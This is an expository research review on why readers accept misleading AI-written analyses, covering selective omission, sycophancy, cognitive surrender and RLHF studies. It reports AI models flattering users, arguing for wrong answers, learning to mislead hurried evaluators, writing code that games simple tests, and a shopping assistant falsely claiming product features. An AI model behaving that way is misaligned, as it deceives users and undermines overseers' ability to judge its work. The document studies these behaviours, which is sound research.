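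In the second experiment, which had measured participants' opinions weeks beforehand, the researchers warned some participants before they wrote that the assistant was biased, and told others afterwards. Neither warning reduced the shift in opinion. This may be because a warning about bias doesn't supply the arguments the assistant left out. *Biased LLMs can Influence Political Decision-Making* (2025) found only a weak correlation between knowing more about AI and being less affected by a biased model.

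Like the earlier persuasion studies, these experiments measured attitudes rather than false acceptance. One-sided selection also shifts people's opinions without AI-written text. In one experiment in *Can biased search results change people's opinions about anything at all?*, the number of people who chose the favoured side of a question rose from 135 to 159 after they used biased search results.

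### Scoring an error that has no false sentence

Asking readers to mark the false statement doesn't show whether they noticed what the coaching summary leaves out. A reader who marks "900 of them had jobs" as false is wrong, and a reader who marks nothing may still have noticed the omission. Researchers can score omissions in three other ways.

Researchers can judge each reader's decision against the full evidence. They tell every reader the agency's £5,000 rule, then count how many choose to extend a scheme that fails it. If other summaries in the experiment lead to the right decision, they can calculate d′ and c as usual. This method needs a clear rule, so it wouldn't work for a question like the value of standardised testing. It also doesn't show who noticed the gap, because some readers will reach the right decision by luck.

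Asking readers what is missing shows this more directly. After deciding, each reader writes down what else she would want to know, and coders who don't know which version she read check whether she named the twelve-month comparison. A vague request for "more data" shouldn't count, since anyone can ask for that. But the question prompts a search the reader might never have made on her own. An open invitation to ask a follow-up question, like the one Kim and colleagues used, is less of a hint that something is missing. The researcher could also charge readers a few pence to open each part of the agency's report and record which parts they pay for.

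Where no decision is clearly right, she can compare readers' conclusions with those of people who read the full text. Suppose 70% of people who read the favourable summary would extend the scheme, compared with 25% of those who read the full report. Some of that 45-point gap may come from reading a shorter text, so a third group should read a balanced summary of the same length. If 30% of that group would extend the scheme, the slanted selection accounts for 40 of the 45 points. The UC San Diego experiment compared summaries with originals but had no balanced summary. Readers of a full report also miss things, as Cole and colleagues found with the heart trial, so those readers' conclusions are an imperfect benchmark.

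For a decision like the agency's, the best main measure is the decision itself, and the question about missing evidence should come only afterwards. The comparison with fully informed readers is more useful for contested subjects, but it measures differences between groups, so it cannot show which individuals the summary misled.

### When selection misleads

Every summary must leave something out. Alessa and colleagues argued that all parts of an interview were relevant, and the academic who oversaw the paper's peer review replied that if so, "there would be no point in summarization". Even the accurate recommendation to end the coaching scheme omits the fact that 300 more people had jobs after three months.

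A summary that covers everything in proportion can still mislead. Zhai and Ching (2026) find that Amazon's AI summaries give too much weight to fake reviews. They argue that the software looks for themes that many reviews share, and that fake reviews resemble one another more than real ones do. Selecting shared themes can therefore favour sellers who buy fake reviews, even though the rule seems neutral.

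The US Federal Trade Commission (FTC)'s definition of deception is a better starting point. *Soft Deception by Design*, a presentation on AI summaries of hotel reviews, lists the FTC's three conditions: the statement is likely to mislead, it would mislead a reasonable consumer, and it matters to the consumer's decision. The summaries exaggerated positive sentiment most for lower-rated hotels and hotels with few reviews, where travellers most need a warning.

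A similar standard for analysis would be that a selection misleads if adding the omitted evidence would bring a reasonable reader's decision, given her purpose, closer to the one the full evidence supports. A change in her decision isn't enough, because irrelevant facts can also change minds. For example, news that one of the coaches had been arrested might turn managers against the scheme, but leaving it out wouldn't make the summary misleading.

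Researchers can test this by adding the omitted fact for a random half of readers. If seeing the 960 turns many managers against extending the scheme, leaving it out was misleading. Adding the three-month result to the other summary shouldn't change the decision of anyone who applies the agency's rule. But it might change the decision of a jobseeker who wants to know whether a coach would help her find work quickly, so the summary could mislead her but not the agency. Researchers therefore have to specify the reader, the purpose and the smallest change in decisions that counts before they judge a text.

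### Crossing omissions with false statements

Park's readers noticed missing steps less often than contradictions, but a missing step in an argument isn't the same as missing evidence. To compare omissions with false statements directly, a researcher could write four versions of the coaching summary, all without a recommendation, and ask readers to apply the £5,000 rule. The table gives the cost per additional person in work, based on the latest comparison in each version.

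| | Comparisons at 3 and 12 months | Comparison at 3 months only |
|---|---|---|
| True cost of coaching (£600 a person) | £15,000, so end it | £4,000, so extend it |
| False cost of coaching (£150 a person) | £3,750, so extend it | £1,000, so extend it |

Either fault alone reverses the decision. A true but irrelevant detail fills the space left by the omission. Every reader can open a one-page report that contains both the true cost and the twelve-month comparison, so the faults are about equally easy to check. Each reader sees one version and makes a decision. She then does two tasks in random order, writing what else she would want to know and marking any statement she thinks is false. The researcher repeats this with about 40 sets of evidence. In half of them, the full evidence favours extending the scheme and the faults point towards ending it.

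She also needs to count false alarms. Suppose readers mark the cost as wrong in 50% of the versions where it is false and 10% of those where it is true. Their d′ for detecting the false statement is then 1.28. If they ask for the twelve-month comparison in 20% of the versions that lack it and 3% of those that include it, their d′ for detecting the omission is 1.04. Much of the gap between the 50% and 20% detection rates therefore comes from readers' greater reluctance to say that something is missing, rather than from omissions being harder to notice.

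The version with both faults shows whether one fault affects whether readers notice the other. If readers ask for the missing comparison less often when the cost is also false, some may stop looking once they find an error, as the BMJ reviewer did. If they ask more often, the false cost has probably made them suspicious.

The same experiment can test warnings. A third of readers would get no warning, a third would read that summaries can leave out important evidence, and a third would read advice to check that every result comes with a comparison. With four versions of the summary, that makes 12 groups. At 390 readers per group, the number calculated earlier for a 10-point difference, she needs at least 4,680 readers. If only the specific advice helps, the warnings about biased writing assistants may have failed because they didn't tell people what to look for.

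## Agreement, flattery and the handing over of judgement

A one-sided summary is easier to accept when it supports what the reader already believes. If a manager has told the chatbot that she likes job coaching, it may have picked the favourable figures because she said so. A manager who has no opinion and asks the chatbot whether to extend the scheme may accept a wrong answer because she has left the evaluation to it.

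### How agreement misleads a careful reader

Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2023) tested five AI assistants in *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models*, a paper that did much to establish sycophancy as a research subject. The assistants praised a text more when the user claimed to like it, often dropped correct answers when the user questioned them, and shifted their answers towards opinions the user had mentioned. Those models are now obsolete, and the experiments examined how models behave, so they don't show whether sycophancy makes users' judgement worse.

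In theory, agreement can mislead even someone who reasons perfectly. Suppose a manager thinks it equally likely that coaching works in every district and that it works in only half of them. She tells a chatbot that she believes it works everywhere and asks for examples, and the chatbot describes five districts where coaching worked. If the chatbot had picked districts at random, each success would be twice as likely if coaching works everywhere. Five successes would multiply her odds by 2⁵ = 32, so she should be 97% sure. But if the chatbot looked for successes because she expected them, it would have found five in either case, and she should still be at 50%.

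*A Rational Analysis of the Effects of Sycophantic AI* (2026) formalizes this argument. A reader assumes examples come from p(d | true process), the distribution the world produces. A sycophantic model draws them from p(d | h\*), the distribution her hypothesis h\* predicts. Even if every example is true, she grows more certain without getting closer to the truth.

In the paper's experiment, people tried to discover a hidden rule about numbers with an AI's help. Among the 105 who used an ordinary GPT model, confidence rose by an average of 5.4 points over three rounds, a small effect that varied widely between people. A comparison group saw random sequences that followed the true rule. Some of these contradicted what people expected, which gave them a chance to find out they were wrong.

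### What sycophantic answers do to users' judgement

*Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence* (2025) reports two preregistered experiments with 1,604 people. In one, people discussed a conflict from their own lives with an AI over eight rounds. In the other, they read an invented dilemma and a single reply, which either affirmed what they had done or agreed with most people's view of the case. Affirming replies made people less inclined to repair the relationship.

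The affirming replies to the invented dilemmas were wrong by the standard of majority opinion, so this comes fairly close to measuring false acceptance. However, the two kinds of reply gave opposite verdicts, so people may have followed whichever verdict they read, welcome or not. To show that agreement itself matters, a researcher would have to give the same verdict to people who already agree with it and people who don't.

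*AI Sycophancy and Decisions* (2026) tested people on tasks with correct answers and on matters of opinion. They chatted with GPT-4o or GPT-5.2 under either ordinary instructions or instructions that made the model more sycophantic. On the tasks with correct answers, an ordinary chat reduced people's error by 0.12 standard deviations and a more sycophantic one by 0.10. After adjustment for differences between people and tasks, the reductions were 0.12 and 0.04, but the gap was still not statistically significant (p = 0.093). On matters of opinion, the more sycophantic chat raised people's certainty by 0.20 standard deviations, clearly more than the 0.13 for the ordinary chat.

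Users are unlikely to complain about sycophancy. In *Mind the Accuracy-Approval Gap* (2026), people rated a deliberately objective AI at 3.66 out of 5 for respect and the most sycophantic version at 4.47. Ratings of the ordinary version did not differ significantly from those of the sycophantic ones. A developer choosing by these ratings would have no reason to pick the objective version.

### Does flattery persuade?

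The best evidence on flattery comes from four experiments in *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?* (Jones, Wong and colleagues, 2026). People answered 30 two-choice questions about science, logic and probability, then discussed five of them with an adviser. The adviser was usually a language model instructed to argue for a particular answer, right or wrong, and allowed to make things up.

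Another model labelled each of the 3,563 conversations for 14 features, such as mathematical arguments, appeals to authority and flattery. Among people who initially disagreed with the model, flattery had the strongest association with giving in. With the other features held constant, the odds of giving in were 1.83 times as high when the model used flattery. If 70% of people give in without flattery, that corresponds to about 81% with it.

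This is a correlation, and the causation could run the other way, because a model may compliment people who are already changing their minds. Jones and colleagues therefore looked only at the model's opening message and adjusted for features of the participant's first message, such as its length and whether it disagreed. The association grew stronger, with an odds ratio of 2.49. But the participant still wrote first, and a friendly or hesitant tone in that message could both attract a compliment and predict a change of mind.

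Persuasion does not require flattery. GPT-5 flattered people in 8% of conversations, compared with 40% for GPT-4.5 on the same questions. It still won over 83% of those who disagreed with it in their first conversation, mostly to the correct answer.

### Cognitive surrender

A reader who has no opinion for an AI to confirm may simply adopt the AI's opinion. In *Thinking—Fast, Slow, and Artificial*, Shaw and Nave (2026) use the term *cognitive surrender* for adopting an AI's answer with minimal scrutiny. They distinguish it from *cognitive offloading*, in which a person hands over a defined task, such as a calculation, but stays in charge of the reasoning.

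In their three experiments, 1,372 people worked on seven puzzles with tempting wrong answers, like the one about the bat and the ball. Most participants could open a chatbot beside each puzzle. Hidden instructions made it give the correct answer about half the time and the tempting wrong one otherwise, always with a short explanation. In the first experiment, people without the chatbot solved 45.8% of the puzzles. People with access to it solved 71.0% when its answer was right and 31.5% when its answer was wrong. The last two figures include puzzles for which people didn't open the chat.

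When people opened the AI chat and received a wrong answer, they adopted it 79.8% of the time. But they opened the chat on only 52.8% of the puzzles where it would have given a wrong answer, so they followed wrong advice on about 42% of those puzzles. People who trusted AI more opened the chat more often and followed more of its wrong answers. The 79.8% rate covers only people who chose to ask, so people who never asked might have rejected more of the same advice.

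Many of those who followed wrong advice would have been wrong anyway, because the chatbot gave the answer that people tend to think of first. Comparing the randomly assigned groups therefore gives a better estimate of the harm. Access to a chatbot with a wrong answer lowered accuracy from 45.8% to 31.5%, a drop of 14.3 percentage points. People opened the chat 52.8% of the time. If access made no difference when they left it closed, wrong advice lowered accuracy by 14.3 ÷ 0.528, or about 27 points, when they opened it. By the same calculation, correct advice raised accuracy by about 46 points.

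Following wrong advice also doesn't prove that someone surrendered. Shaw and Nave count every adopted wrong answer as surrender, but they didn't record how people checked the answers. Their data therefore can't be used to distinguish a person who studied the explanation and found it convincing from one who copied the answer unread.

### Time pressure, payment and feedback

In the second experiment, some people had 30 seconds per puzzle. In the third, some people earned 20 cents and a lottery entry for each correct answer, and were told after each puzzle whether they had been right. The table shows what people did after opening the chat. d′ and c are calculated from the rates at which they followed its advice.

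| Condition | Correct advice followed | Wrong advice followed | d′ | c |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First experiment | 92.7% | 79.8% | 0.62 | −1.14 |
| Second: no time limit | 80.3% | 74.6% | 0.19 | −0.76 |
| Second: 30 seconds | 67.4% | 72.3% | −0.14 | −0.52 |
| Third: no payment or feedback | 87.6% | 80.0% | 0.31 | −1.00 |
| Third: payment and feedback | 92.2% | 57.7% | 1.22 | −0.81 |

Among people working without the chatbot, the time limit reduced accuracy from 46.9% to 32.6%. The time limit had no reliable effect on how well people told good advice from bad (p = 0.102). Late answers counted as wrong, which may explain part of why people followed correct advice less often. Under the time limit, people who used the chatbot at least twice solved 71.3% of the puzzles when its advice was right and 12.1% when it was wrong.

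Payment and feedback made people much better judges of the advice. They rejected more than twice as many wrong answers and accepted slightly more correct ones, so d′ rose from 0.31 to 1.22 while c changed little. The chatbot erred at random, so learning that one answer was wrong didn't help people predict whether the next would be. They probably worked harder on the puzzles, since their accuracy without the chatbot also rose, from 42.4% to 64.2%. The same people received both payment and feedback, so the experiment can't show whether one or both helped.

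### The loss of "I don't know"

Someone who can't tell whether an answer is right can decline to answer. *AI advice suppresses people's willingness to say "I don't know"* (Marcoccia, Quattrociocchi and Capraro, 2026) reports five experiments in which 3,132 people answered questions about small visual details in films, such as the colour of a turtle. The researchers chose details that are hard to find in online text, and the language model they used nearly always answered incorrectly.

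In the first experiment, people without AI declined to answer 36% of the questions, while those who could consult it declined 6%. In the last experiment, the AI's advice appeared automatically, and the share of questions declined fell from 35% to 1%. The effect therefore can't be explained only by who chooses to consult the AI. When no money was at stake, people with the AI answered 9.2% of the questions correctly, compared with 27.5% for those without it. In the one experiment that measured confidence, it averaged 75.9 out of 100 with the AI and 29.6 without.

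Marcoccia and colleagues suggest that a fluent answer lowers the threshold at which people decide they know enough to respond. But people could also have kept the same threshold and become more confident. In three of the experiments, some participants won 10 cents for a correct answer, lost 10 cents for a wrong one and got nothing for declining, so answering was worthwhile if they thought they were more than 50% likely to be right. With AI advice and money at stake, their confidence averaged 73.5, so it made sense for them to answer, and their mistake was believing the advice.

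In the experiment that reminded people of the payments before every question, those with AI access lost an average of about 36 cents over the six questions, compared with 3 cents for those without. The payments made people consult the AI less and decline more often, but they still declined only 8% of the questions when they had access to it.

Marcoccia and colleagues argue that participants could not have been sensibly delegating to a reliable tool, because the advice was almost always wrong. But the participants didn't know that, and someone whose chatbot has usually been right has some reason to believe it about a film. Marcoccia and colleagues acknowledge that nobody has tested whether "I don't know" answers disappear to the same degree when the advice is usually correct. If they do, people would mostly be replacing "I don't know" with right answers.

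### When deferring is reasonable

Shaw and Nave write that cognitive surrender is "not inherently irrational". In *Thinking Fast, Slow, Artificially* (2026), an account of their work written for managers, Wharton Executive Education likewise accepts that people may reasonably defer to AI on well-defined tasks where it is more accurate than they are.

The puzzle data support this. If the chatbot is right on a share *a* of the puzzles, and people use it as they did in the first experiment, their accuracy will be:

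*a* × 71.0% + (1 − *a*) × 31.5%

With a chatbot that is right half the time, this comes to about 51%, which is better than the 45.8% people managed alone. They would do worse than alone only if the chatbot were right less than about 36% of the time. With one that is right 90% of the time, they would reach 67%, mainly because they would ignore it too often, while somebody who copied every answer would reach 90%.

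Whether deferring is reasonable also depends on the reader's job. A manager who wants the best available answer can accept analyses from a system that is right more often than she is. She can't do this if her job is to catch the system's errors before signing off, because accepting everything lets every error through, however accurate the system is.

### What people learn from a track record

If people defer for good reasons, they should defer less to a system that keeps getting things wrong. Jones and colleagues tested this in their third experiment. In each participant's first four conversations, GPT-4.5 argued either for the right answer every time or for the wrong one every time. Only some participants learned the correct answer after each conversation. In the fifth, the model always argued against the correct answer that the participant had been surest of (participants were 95% confident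 on average). The table shows how many people gave up that answer.

| | Model had always been right | Model had always been wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Feedback after each conversation | 67% | 21% |
| No feedback | 38% | 48% |

All four figures are false acceptance rates, because the model was wrong in every final conversation. Feedback protected people from the model with a bad record, but it seems to have made them more vulnerable to the one with a good record, since 67% accepted its false answer with feedback and 38% without. A good record gives people a reason to trust a system in general, but it doesn't help them recognise the system's wrong answers.

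Without feedback, people's trust in the two models did not differ significantly (38% and 48%). Both models were designed to agree with two of the participant's first four answers and disagree with the other two, so people could tell which was reliable only from the quality of its arguments. They did respond to that quality during those first conversations. Among people who disagreed with the model, 81% gave in when it was right and 48% when it was wrong. Yet those who resisted its false arguments didn't go on to distrust it.

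These results come from models instructed to mislead and participants who earned nothing for being right. People may be warier when they have something to lose, and ordinary mistakes may be easier or harder to spot than deliberate deception.

The fourth experiment bears on whether people miss more errors from a model than from a person. The adviser was either GPT-5 or another participant, and in the last conversation the adviser argued for the right answer about half the time. People accepted 78% of GPT-5's correct answers and 63% of its wrong ones (d′ of about 0.44). With human advisers, they accepted 65% and 33% (d′ of about 0.83). People seemed better at telling right advice from wrong when it came from a human, but the difference in how much being right helped an adviser persuade them was not significant (p = 0.271).

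However, most of the gap for human advisers came from those who had to argue against their own original answer. People accepted 74% of these advisers' correct answers and only 26% of their wrong ones, perhaps because it is hard to argue well for something you believe is false. When advisers argued for their original answer, people accepted 56% of the correct answers and 43% of the wrong ones, a d′ of only about 0.33. The numbers are small, but there is no sign that a person's honest mistakes were easier to detect than GPT-5's false arguments.

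### Making people answer first

Feedback is often late or unavailable, so designers have looked for ways to make people think before they see the advice. In *To Trust or to Think* (2021), Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos asked 199 people to choose lower-carbohydrate substitutes for ingredients in meals. Some had to decide before seeing the AI's suggestion, some had to request it, and some had to wait for it. As a group, these designs reduced reliance on wrong advice compared with simply showing an explanation, but people gave the lowest ratings to the designs that helped them most.

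Later experiments suggest that answering before seeing the AI's advice is not enough. Everyone in the study by Jones and colleagues did this, and many still gave up correct answers they had been almost certain of. In the hiring experiment by Chen and colleagues, people also judged each candidate without the AI first, yet when they knew more than the AI, they still ended up agreeing with it about 80% of the time. Neither study included a group that saw the advice before answering, so they can't show how much worse people would have done without this step.

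Answering first could also reduce false acceptance just by making people defend their answer against all advice, good or bad. In the decisions that Berger and colleagues reanalysed, people rejected most advice that contradicted their own judgement, even when the AI was right. A test of this remedy therefore also has to report how often people accept correct advice.

People who write down their own answer before asking a chatbot should do so where the model can't read it. If a manager types "I think we should extend the scheme" before asking for an analysis, a sycophantic model can supply reasons to extend it. The analysis would then only repeat her own view.

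### An experiment on agreement and praise

People who favour a conclusion often know different things from people who oppose it, so a researcher should assign the opinion at random. She could give half the readers a true report to read first about a clinic where text reminders worked well, and give the other half a true report about a clinic where they failed. A quick survey would show whether the reports had changed the readers' opinions.

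Each reader then gets either a correct version of the clinic analysis or the version that wrongly recommends reminders because it takes a quarter of all 4,000 appointments. For half the readers, the text opens with praise, such as "Your question shows a real understanding of how clinics work", and for the rest it opens with a neutral sentence of the same length. Across the whole set, half the planted errors should lead to advice against buying.

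Readers would decide whether to accept the analysis and mark any step they think is wrong. A difference in acceptance alone would be ambiguous, because what happened at another clinic gives readers some reason to accept or reject the recommendation. But the other clinic's results have no bearing on whether reminders can prevent 1,000 missed appointments when patients miss only 800. If readers who like the conclusion mark that step less often, but mark correct steps at least as often, agreement has made them worse at finding the error. Praise can be tested the same way. Because the researcher assigns praise at random, a difference between the groups would show that praise caused it, which the association between flattery and success cannot show.

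### An experiment on handing over judgement

A researcher needs to separate the effect of advice from differences between people who seek it and people who don't. She would ask readers whether they want the chatbot's analysis of a decision, then show or withhold it at random, whatever they answered. Among readers who wanted the analysis, comparing those who got it with those who didn't would show how it affects people who ask for it. The same comparison among readers who declined would show the effect of unsolicited advice.

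She would also vary three other things at random:

- Readers learn, truthfully, that the chatbot is right either 50% or 90% of the time.
- Half write down their own answer first, where the chatbot can't see it.
- Readers receive payment for correct decisions, feedback after each one, both or neither.

Everyone can answer "I don't know", and the researcher logs which parts of the evidence they open. She includes the same few wrong analyses in both sets so that she can compare the two levels of accuracy fairly.

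Readers who defer for good reasons should accept those wrong analyses less often, and open more of the evidence, when they know the chatbot is right only half the time. If they accept them equally often at both levels of reliability, they are not taking its reliability into account. If answering first lowers acceptance of wrong analyses much more than of correct ones, it has helped people judge, and an office could reasonably require it before a manager signs. If it lowers both equally, the office would do better to pay for a second check on the few decisions where a mistake is expensive.

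## Whether training teaches models to convince rather than to be correct

Flattery, confident wording and long lists of claims may be common in AI-written text partly because raters give them higher scores during RLHF. If raters regularly miss the same kinds of mistakes, training on their ratings could make a model more convincing without making it correct more often.

### The argument from an imperfect reward

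*Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (Wen, Zhong and colleagues, 2024) distinguishes three quantities. *True correctness* is what the developer wants, but establishing it can take several experts with unlimited time. *Human approval* is whether an evaluator, usually in a hurry, judges an answer correct. The *training reward* is an automatic score that approximates human approval, used because asking a person about every answer during training would cost too much.

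Training directly raises only the reward. Raters' random mistakes mostly average out when a reward model learns from thousands of ratings, but predictable ones don't. If raters tend to accept an analysis because it quotes a trial, the reward model will score analyses that quote trials highly. The language model then gets a higher reward for quoting trials, whether or not they support its conclusion. Evaluators who share the raters' tendency will approve more of its answers, even if no more of them are correct. *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* (2026) derives conditions under which a bias in preference data passes through the reward into a model's behaviour.

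A model can earn a high reward for text that people would not approve of. An early summarisation model learned to score well on an automatic measure by writing summaries that people could barely read. Only a test with human evaluators can show whether a model has learned to exploit weaknesses that people share with such measures.

How much a model gains by being correct depends on how well evaluators can tell. If a is the share of correct answers, then:

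approval = a × hit rate + (1 − a) × false acceptance rate

Suppose half of a model's answers are correct, and evaluators accept 70% of the correct ones and 50% of the wrong ones, so the overall approval rate is 60%. To reach 65%, the model could raise its accuracy from 50% to 75%, or it could make its wrong answers convincing enough that evaluators accept 60% of them. If evaluators instead accepted 95% of correct answers and 5% of wrong ones, raising accuracy by less than 6 percentage points would increase approval by the same 5 points. Training on approval therefore rewards accuracy less when evaluators are worse at telling correct answers from wrong ones.

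### Two tasks, before and after training

Wen and colleagues tested this on two tasks. In the first, a small model based on Llama 2 answered questions about passages of around 5,000 tokens by choosing between a right and a wrong answer and writing an argument for its choice. The researchers trained it separately with two reward models. The *task-specific* one imitated people's judgements of such arguments, and the *general* one had learned from users of Chatbot Arena, a website for comparing chatbots' answers.

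In the second task, another small model wrote programs to solve algorithmic problems. Each problem came with about 34 tests, and a program counted as correct if it passed them all. But the model was rewarded for any program that passed the two simplest, because evaluators in a pilot study had typically written two or three simple tests.

The evaluators for the first task were 35 readers hired through the freelance site Upwork, mostly teachers, writers, editors and college students. They had the passage and three minutes per question. The evaluators for the second task were 10 engineering and computer science students, who had ten minutes per program and could run it. Each group judged answers to 250 questions and was paid more for correct judgements. Neither group knew whether an answer came from the model before or after training.

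| | Questions, task-specific reward | Questions, general reward | Programming |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rise in approval | 6.0 points | 9.4 points | 14.3 points |
| Evaluators' error rate | 42.9% → 58.5% | 40.8% → 48.2% | 31.3% → 45.7% |
| False acceptance rate | 41.0% → 65.1% | 46.7% → 70.2% | 29.6% → 47.9% |

The models' correctness barely changed. With the task-specific reward, evaluators ended up wrong 58.5% of the time, which is worse than chance.

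These figures also show that evaluators became worse at telling correct answers from wrong ones, not just readier to accept everything. The approval rate minus evaluators' error rate equals the share of answers that were correct and accepted, minus the share that were correct and rejected. If about half the answers to the reading questions were correct throughout, acceptance of correct answers fell by about 10 points with the task-specific reward and rose by about 2 with the general one. In programming it hardly changed. Acceptance of wrong answers rose much more in all three cases.

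Wen and colleagues calculated the false acceptance rates only from questions that both versions of the model got wrong. This avoids comparing easy mistakes with hard ones. Each reading question had only one wrong option, so both versions gave the same wrong answer and differed only in how they argued for it. In programming, the two versions could be wrong in different ways.

This restriction leaves roughly 100 questions per comparison. If one person judged each answer, the 24.1-point rise with the task-specific reward is uncertain by about 13 points either way, so the evidence that there was a rise is stronger than the evidence for its size. Between 71% and 90% of evaluators, depending on the setting, made more mistakes after the model was trained, so the effect wasn't due to a few gullible people. They also didn't try less hard, since readers used their full three minutes both before and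 after training, and the students spent slightly longer on the trained model's programs.

However, readers had only three minutes, and a passage of 5,000 tokens takes about 15 minutes to read at an ordinary pace, so they could only look up parts of it. The results don't show how many of the trained model's errors they would have caught with enough time.

In a further run, the researchers rewarded true correctness instead. Correctness rose, and false acceptance increased much less than it had with the imperfect rewards, so it is unlikely that just any training would have produced the main result. In the reading task, though, this reward did not improve the arguments, and evaluators often answered "unsure", which counted as rejection. The smaller increase in false acceptance was therefore partly due to poor arguments rather than to evaluators finding mistakes.

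### How the wrong answers changed

The evaluators' comments suggest why the trained models were harder to judge. Before training, the question-answering model often invented irrelevant evidence, or started out defending one answer and ended up defending the other. After training, its invented evidence fitted its answer better, and it picked out passages from the text that seemed to support that answer. Its arguments were also more consistent, and their faulty causal steps were less obvious.

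The trained programming model wrote programs that passed the evaluators' own tests but failed many of the official ones. In one example, its program passed every test the evaluator wrote but only 26.8% of the official tests, while the earlier version's program passed 58.3% of the official tests. The trained model's programs also had fewer functions and a more complicated structure, so evaluators relied on tests rather than following the logic, and they contained fewer of the common mistakes that evaluators looked for first.

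These are selected examples, and Wen and colleagues did not vary the tactics separately. The study therefore shows that the trained models' answers misled people more, but not how much each tactic contributed. The programming result also follows quite directly from the reward, which depended only on passing simple tests.

### The critique

Chandna, Fluri and Carroll (2026), in *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*, dispute that this was ordinary training. Their critique appeared in the blog track of ICLR, the machine learning conference that had published the original study a year earlier. They had planned to extend the study but found problems when they reran its code.

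The reward model for the reading questions was given the question, the two options and the argument, but not the story, so it could reward an argument for sounding right but could not check it. During training, the language model was given only the first few hundred tokens of each story, so it could learn to argue well for a guess even when it couldn't find the answer. When the critics asked GPT-4o whether the shortened stories still contained enough information to settle the question, it classified 86–88% as insufficient. In their rerun of the original set-up, the trained model gave the same letter, always A or always B, about 98% of the time.

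The programming task had a milder version of the problem. The code cut off about a third of the problem descriptions, and programs could not exceed 384 tokens. Chandna and colleagues suggest that this limit favoured dense code, which would help explain why the trained model's programs were hard to read.

They then repeated the reading task with the general reward, but gave both models the full story, replaced Llama 2 with the newer Llama 3.1, had the model reason before answering, and rewrote the reward model's instructions. Accuracy rose from 49% to 72% during training, whereas it had stayed at about 50% in the original study.

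To find out which change mattered, they kept the newer model and prompts but took the full stories away again. Accuracy stayed close to chance, so access to the stories accounts for most of the improvement. But *reward hacking*, which they define here as rising reward with falling accuracy, did not return. This contradicts their summary, which attributes the reward hacking "entirely" to the missing information. If that were the only cause, removing the stories should have brought it back. The newer model or the new prompts must also have made a difference, but they did not test the two separately.

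Their definition is also narrower than the original claim. In the original set-up, accuracy fell by only about 2 points, but Wen and colleagues' argument requires only that approval rise without a matching rise in correctness. A model whose accuracy stayed near chance could still have learned to write more convincing arguments, and the rerun couldn't detect this because it included no human evaluators. Chandna and colleagues also didn't retrain the models for the other two settings. They say that each run took about three days on eight high-end processors and that their budget was tight.

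Wen's control run is another problem for the critique. Correctness rose when the reward was true correctness. If that run used the same shortened stories, they must have left the model something to learn, which is possible because a story too short to settle a question can still make one answer more likely.

### The reply, and what remains of the finding

Wen's team replied that the flaws in the reward were part of the design. The reward model judged answers without the article in order to imitate people who don't have time to check every answer against a long text. They said that shortening inputs is common in training software, and that many companies may lack the computing power to avoid it. They had not prompted the model to deceive anyone or explicitly rewarded it for doing so.

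The last point is fair, but it doesn't make the training ordinary. A hurried reader can look up a quotation, which this reward model couldn't do. The earlier experiments Wen's team cited as a precedent gave judges other help, such as a tool that checked quotations against the story. Chandna and colleagues also point out that the original paper, which describes its method as standard, mentions neither the shortened stories nor the missing ones.

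If the training was unusual, we can't use the study to estimate how often ordinary RLHF makes models misleading, or by how much. But a fault in the training code doesn't change how people judged the answers. They had the full passage and still accepted 65% or 70% of the trained models' wrong answers. The study is still good evidence that training against a judge who cannot check the facts can produce arguments that mislead people who can check only a few of them.

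That situation may arise outside the laboratory when raters assess a long technical report without access to its sources. The study provides no evidence about how often developers train on such ratings.

### Newer models

Later experiments suggest that training can make a model more correct at one stage and more convincing at another. In *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, Kenton, Janzer and colleagues (2026) trained a Gemini 2.5 Flash-class model on difficult mathematics, with a weaker model as the judge. Training with this judge first raised accuracy from slightly below 67% to a peak of about 73%. With more training, the reward kept rising while accuracy fell, and the judge became worse at telling right solutions from wrong ones.

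When a second copy of the model argued against each solution before the judge decided, accuracy reached about 75% and then held up better. With training on the correct answers, accuracy reached 77%. This critic needed a strict word limit because without one it won almost every time by writing at length.

Stopping early may therefore avoid much of the harm. In *Calibrated Decision Rewards* (2026), 100 steps of training on an AI judge's verdicts raised accuracy on a set of 500 mathematics problems from 72.2% to 76.8%. Training on the answer key raised it to 76.9%. The judge's imperfect reward clearly made the model more accurate, but the run was too short to show whether accuracy would later have fallen. Developers may not know when to stop on tasks without an answer key.

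How much a model can gain by being convincing also depends on how often it is wrong. In *More Convincing, Not More Correct*, Zhou (2026) trained a small Qwen3 model on its own verdicts about its answers to school mathematics problems. Without written reasoning, the model answered only about 20% of them correctly. Training raised the share of its own answers that it accepted from 72% to 94%, but accuracy didn't improve. This inflation did not occur when Zhou rewarded correct answers instead.

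With written reasoning, the model was right about 84% of the time, and after training the share of answers the judge accepted exceeded the model's accuracy by only 9 points. This small gap is less reassuring than it looks, because acceptance can't exceed 100% and so the gap can't exceed the share of wrong answers. The judge still accepted 54% of the wrong answers.

In both of these experiments with falling or flat accuracy, the evaluator was an AI model, and people may not share its weaknesses. *Learning to Reason from Reference Samples Alone* (2026) trained a model to write grant abstracts that an AI judge would mistake for real ones, and also tested it on experts who held or were studying for doctorates in biomedical fields. The model's rate of fooling the experts rose from 44% to 55%, so what it learned from an AI judge also worked on people. But mistaking an abstract for a real one doesn't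 mean the experts missed an error in it, and the researchers' own inspection suggested that the scientific arguments had become more coherent.

Training for users' satisfaction may be riskier than training on the judgements of paid raters. In *Machine Bullshit*, Liang, Hu and colleagues (2025) tested a Llama 3 model as a shopping assistant before and after it was trained to please customers. When the assistant had no information about a feature the customer wanted, it claimed that the product had it 20.9% of the time before training and 84.5% afterwards. When its information showed that the feature was missing, the figures were 11.8% and 67.9%. The researchers estimated the model's "beliefs" from the probabilities it assigned, and concluded that it had mostly stopped reporting the truth rather than become confused about it.

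Chandna and colleagues make the same distinction between users and raters. They accept that training on users' feedback has produced misleading behaviour in real products, and doubt only that Wen's experiment shows much about training on raters' judgements. Liang and colleagues measured what the assistant claimed, not whether customers believed it, so their study doesn't provide the missing evidence from people either.

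### A before-and-after study

None of these newer studies measured how often people accept a model's wrong answers before and after training. A study that did so could start from one recent model and train copies of it on the same questions with three different rewards:

- ratings from people who have the source documents and enough time to use them
- ratings from people who see only the question and the model's answer
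- true correctness

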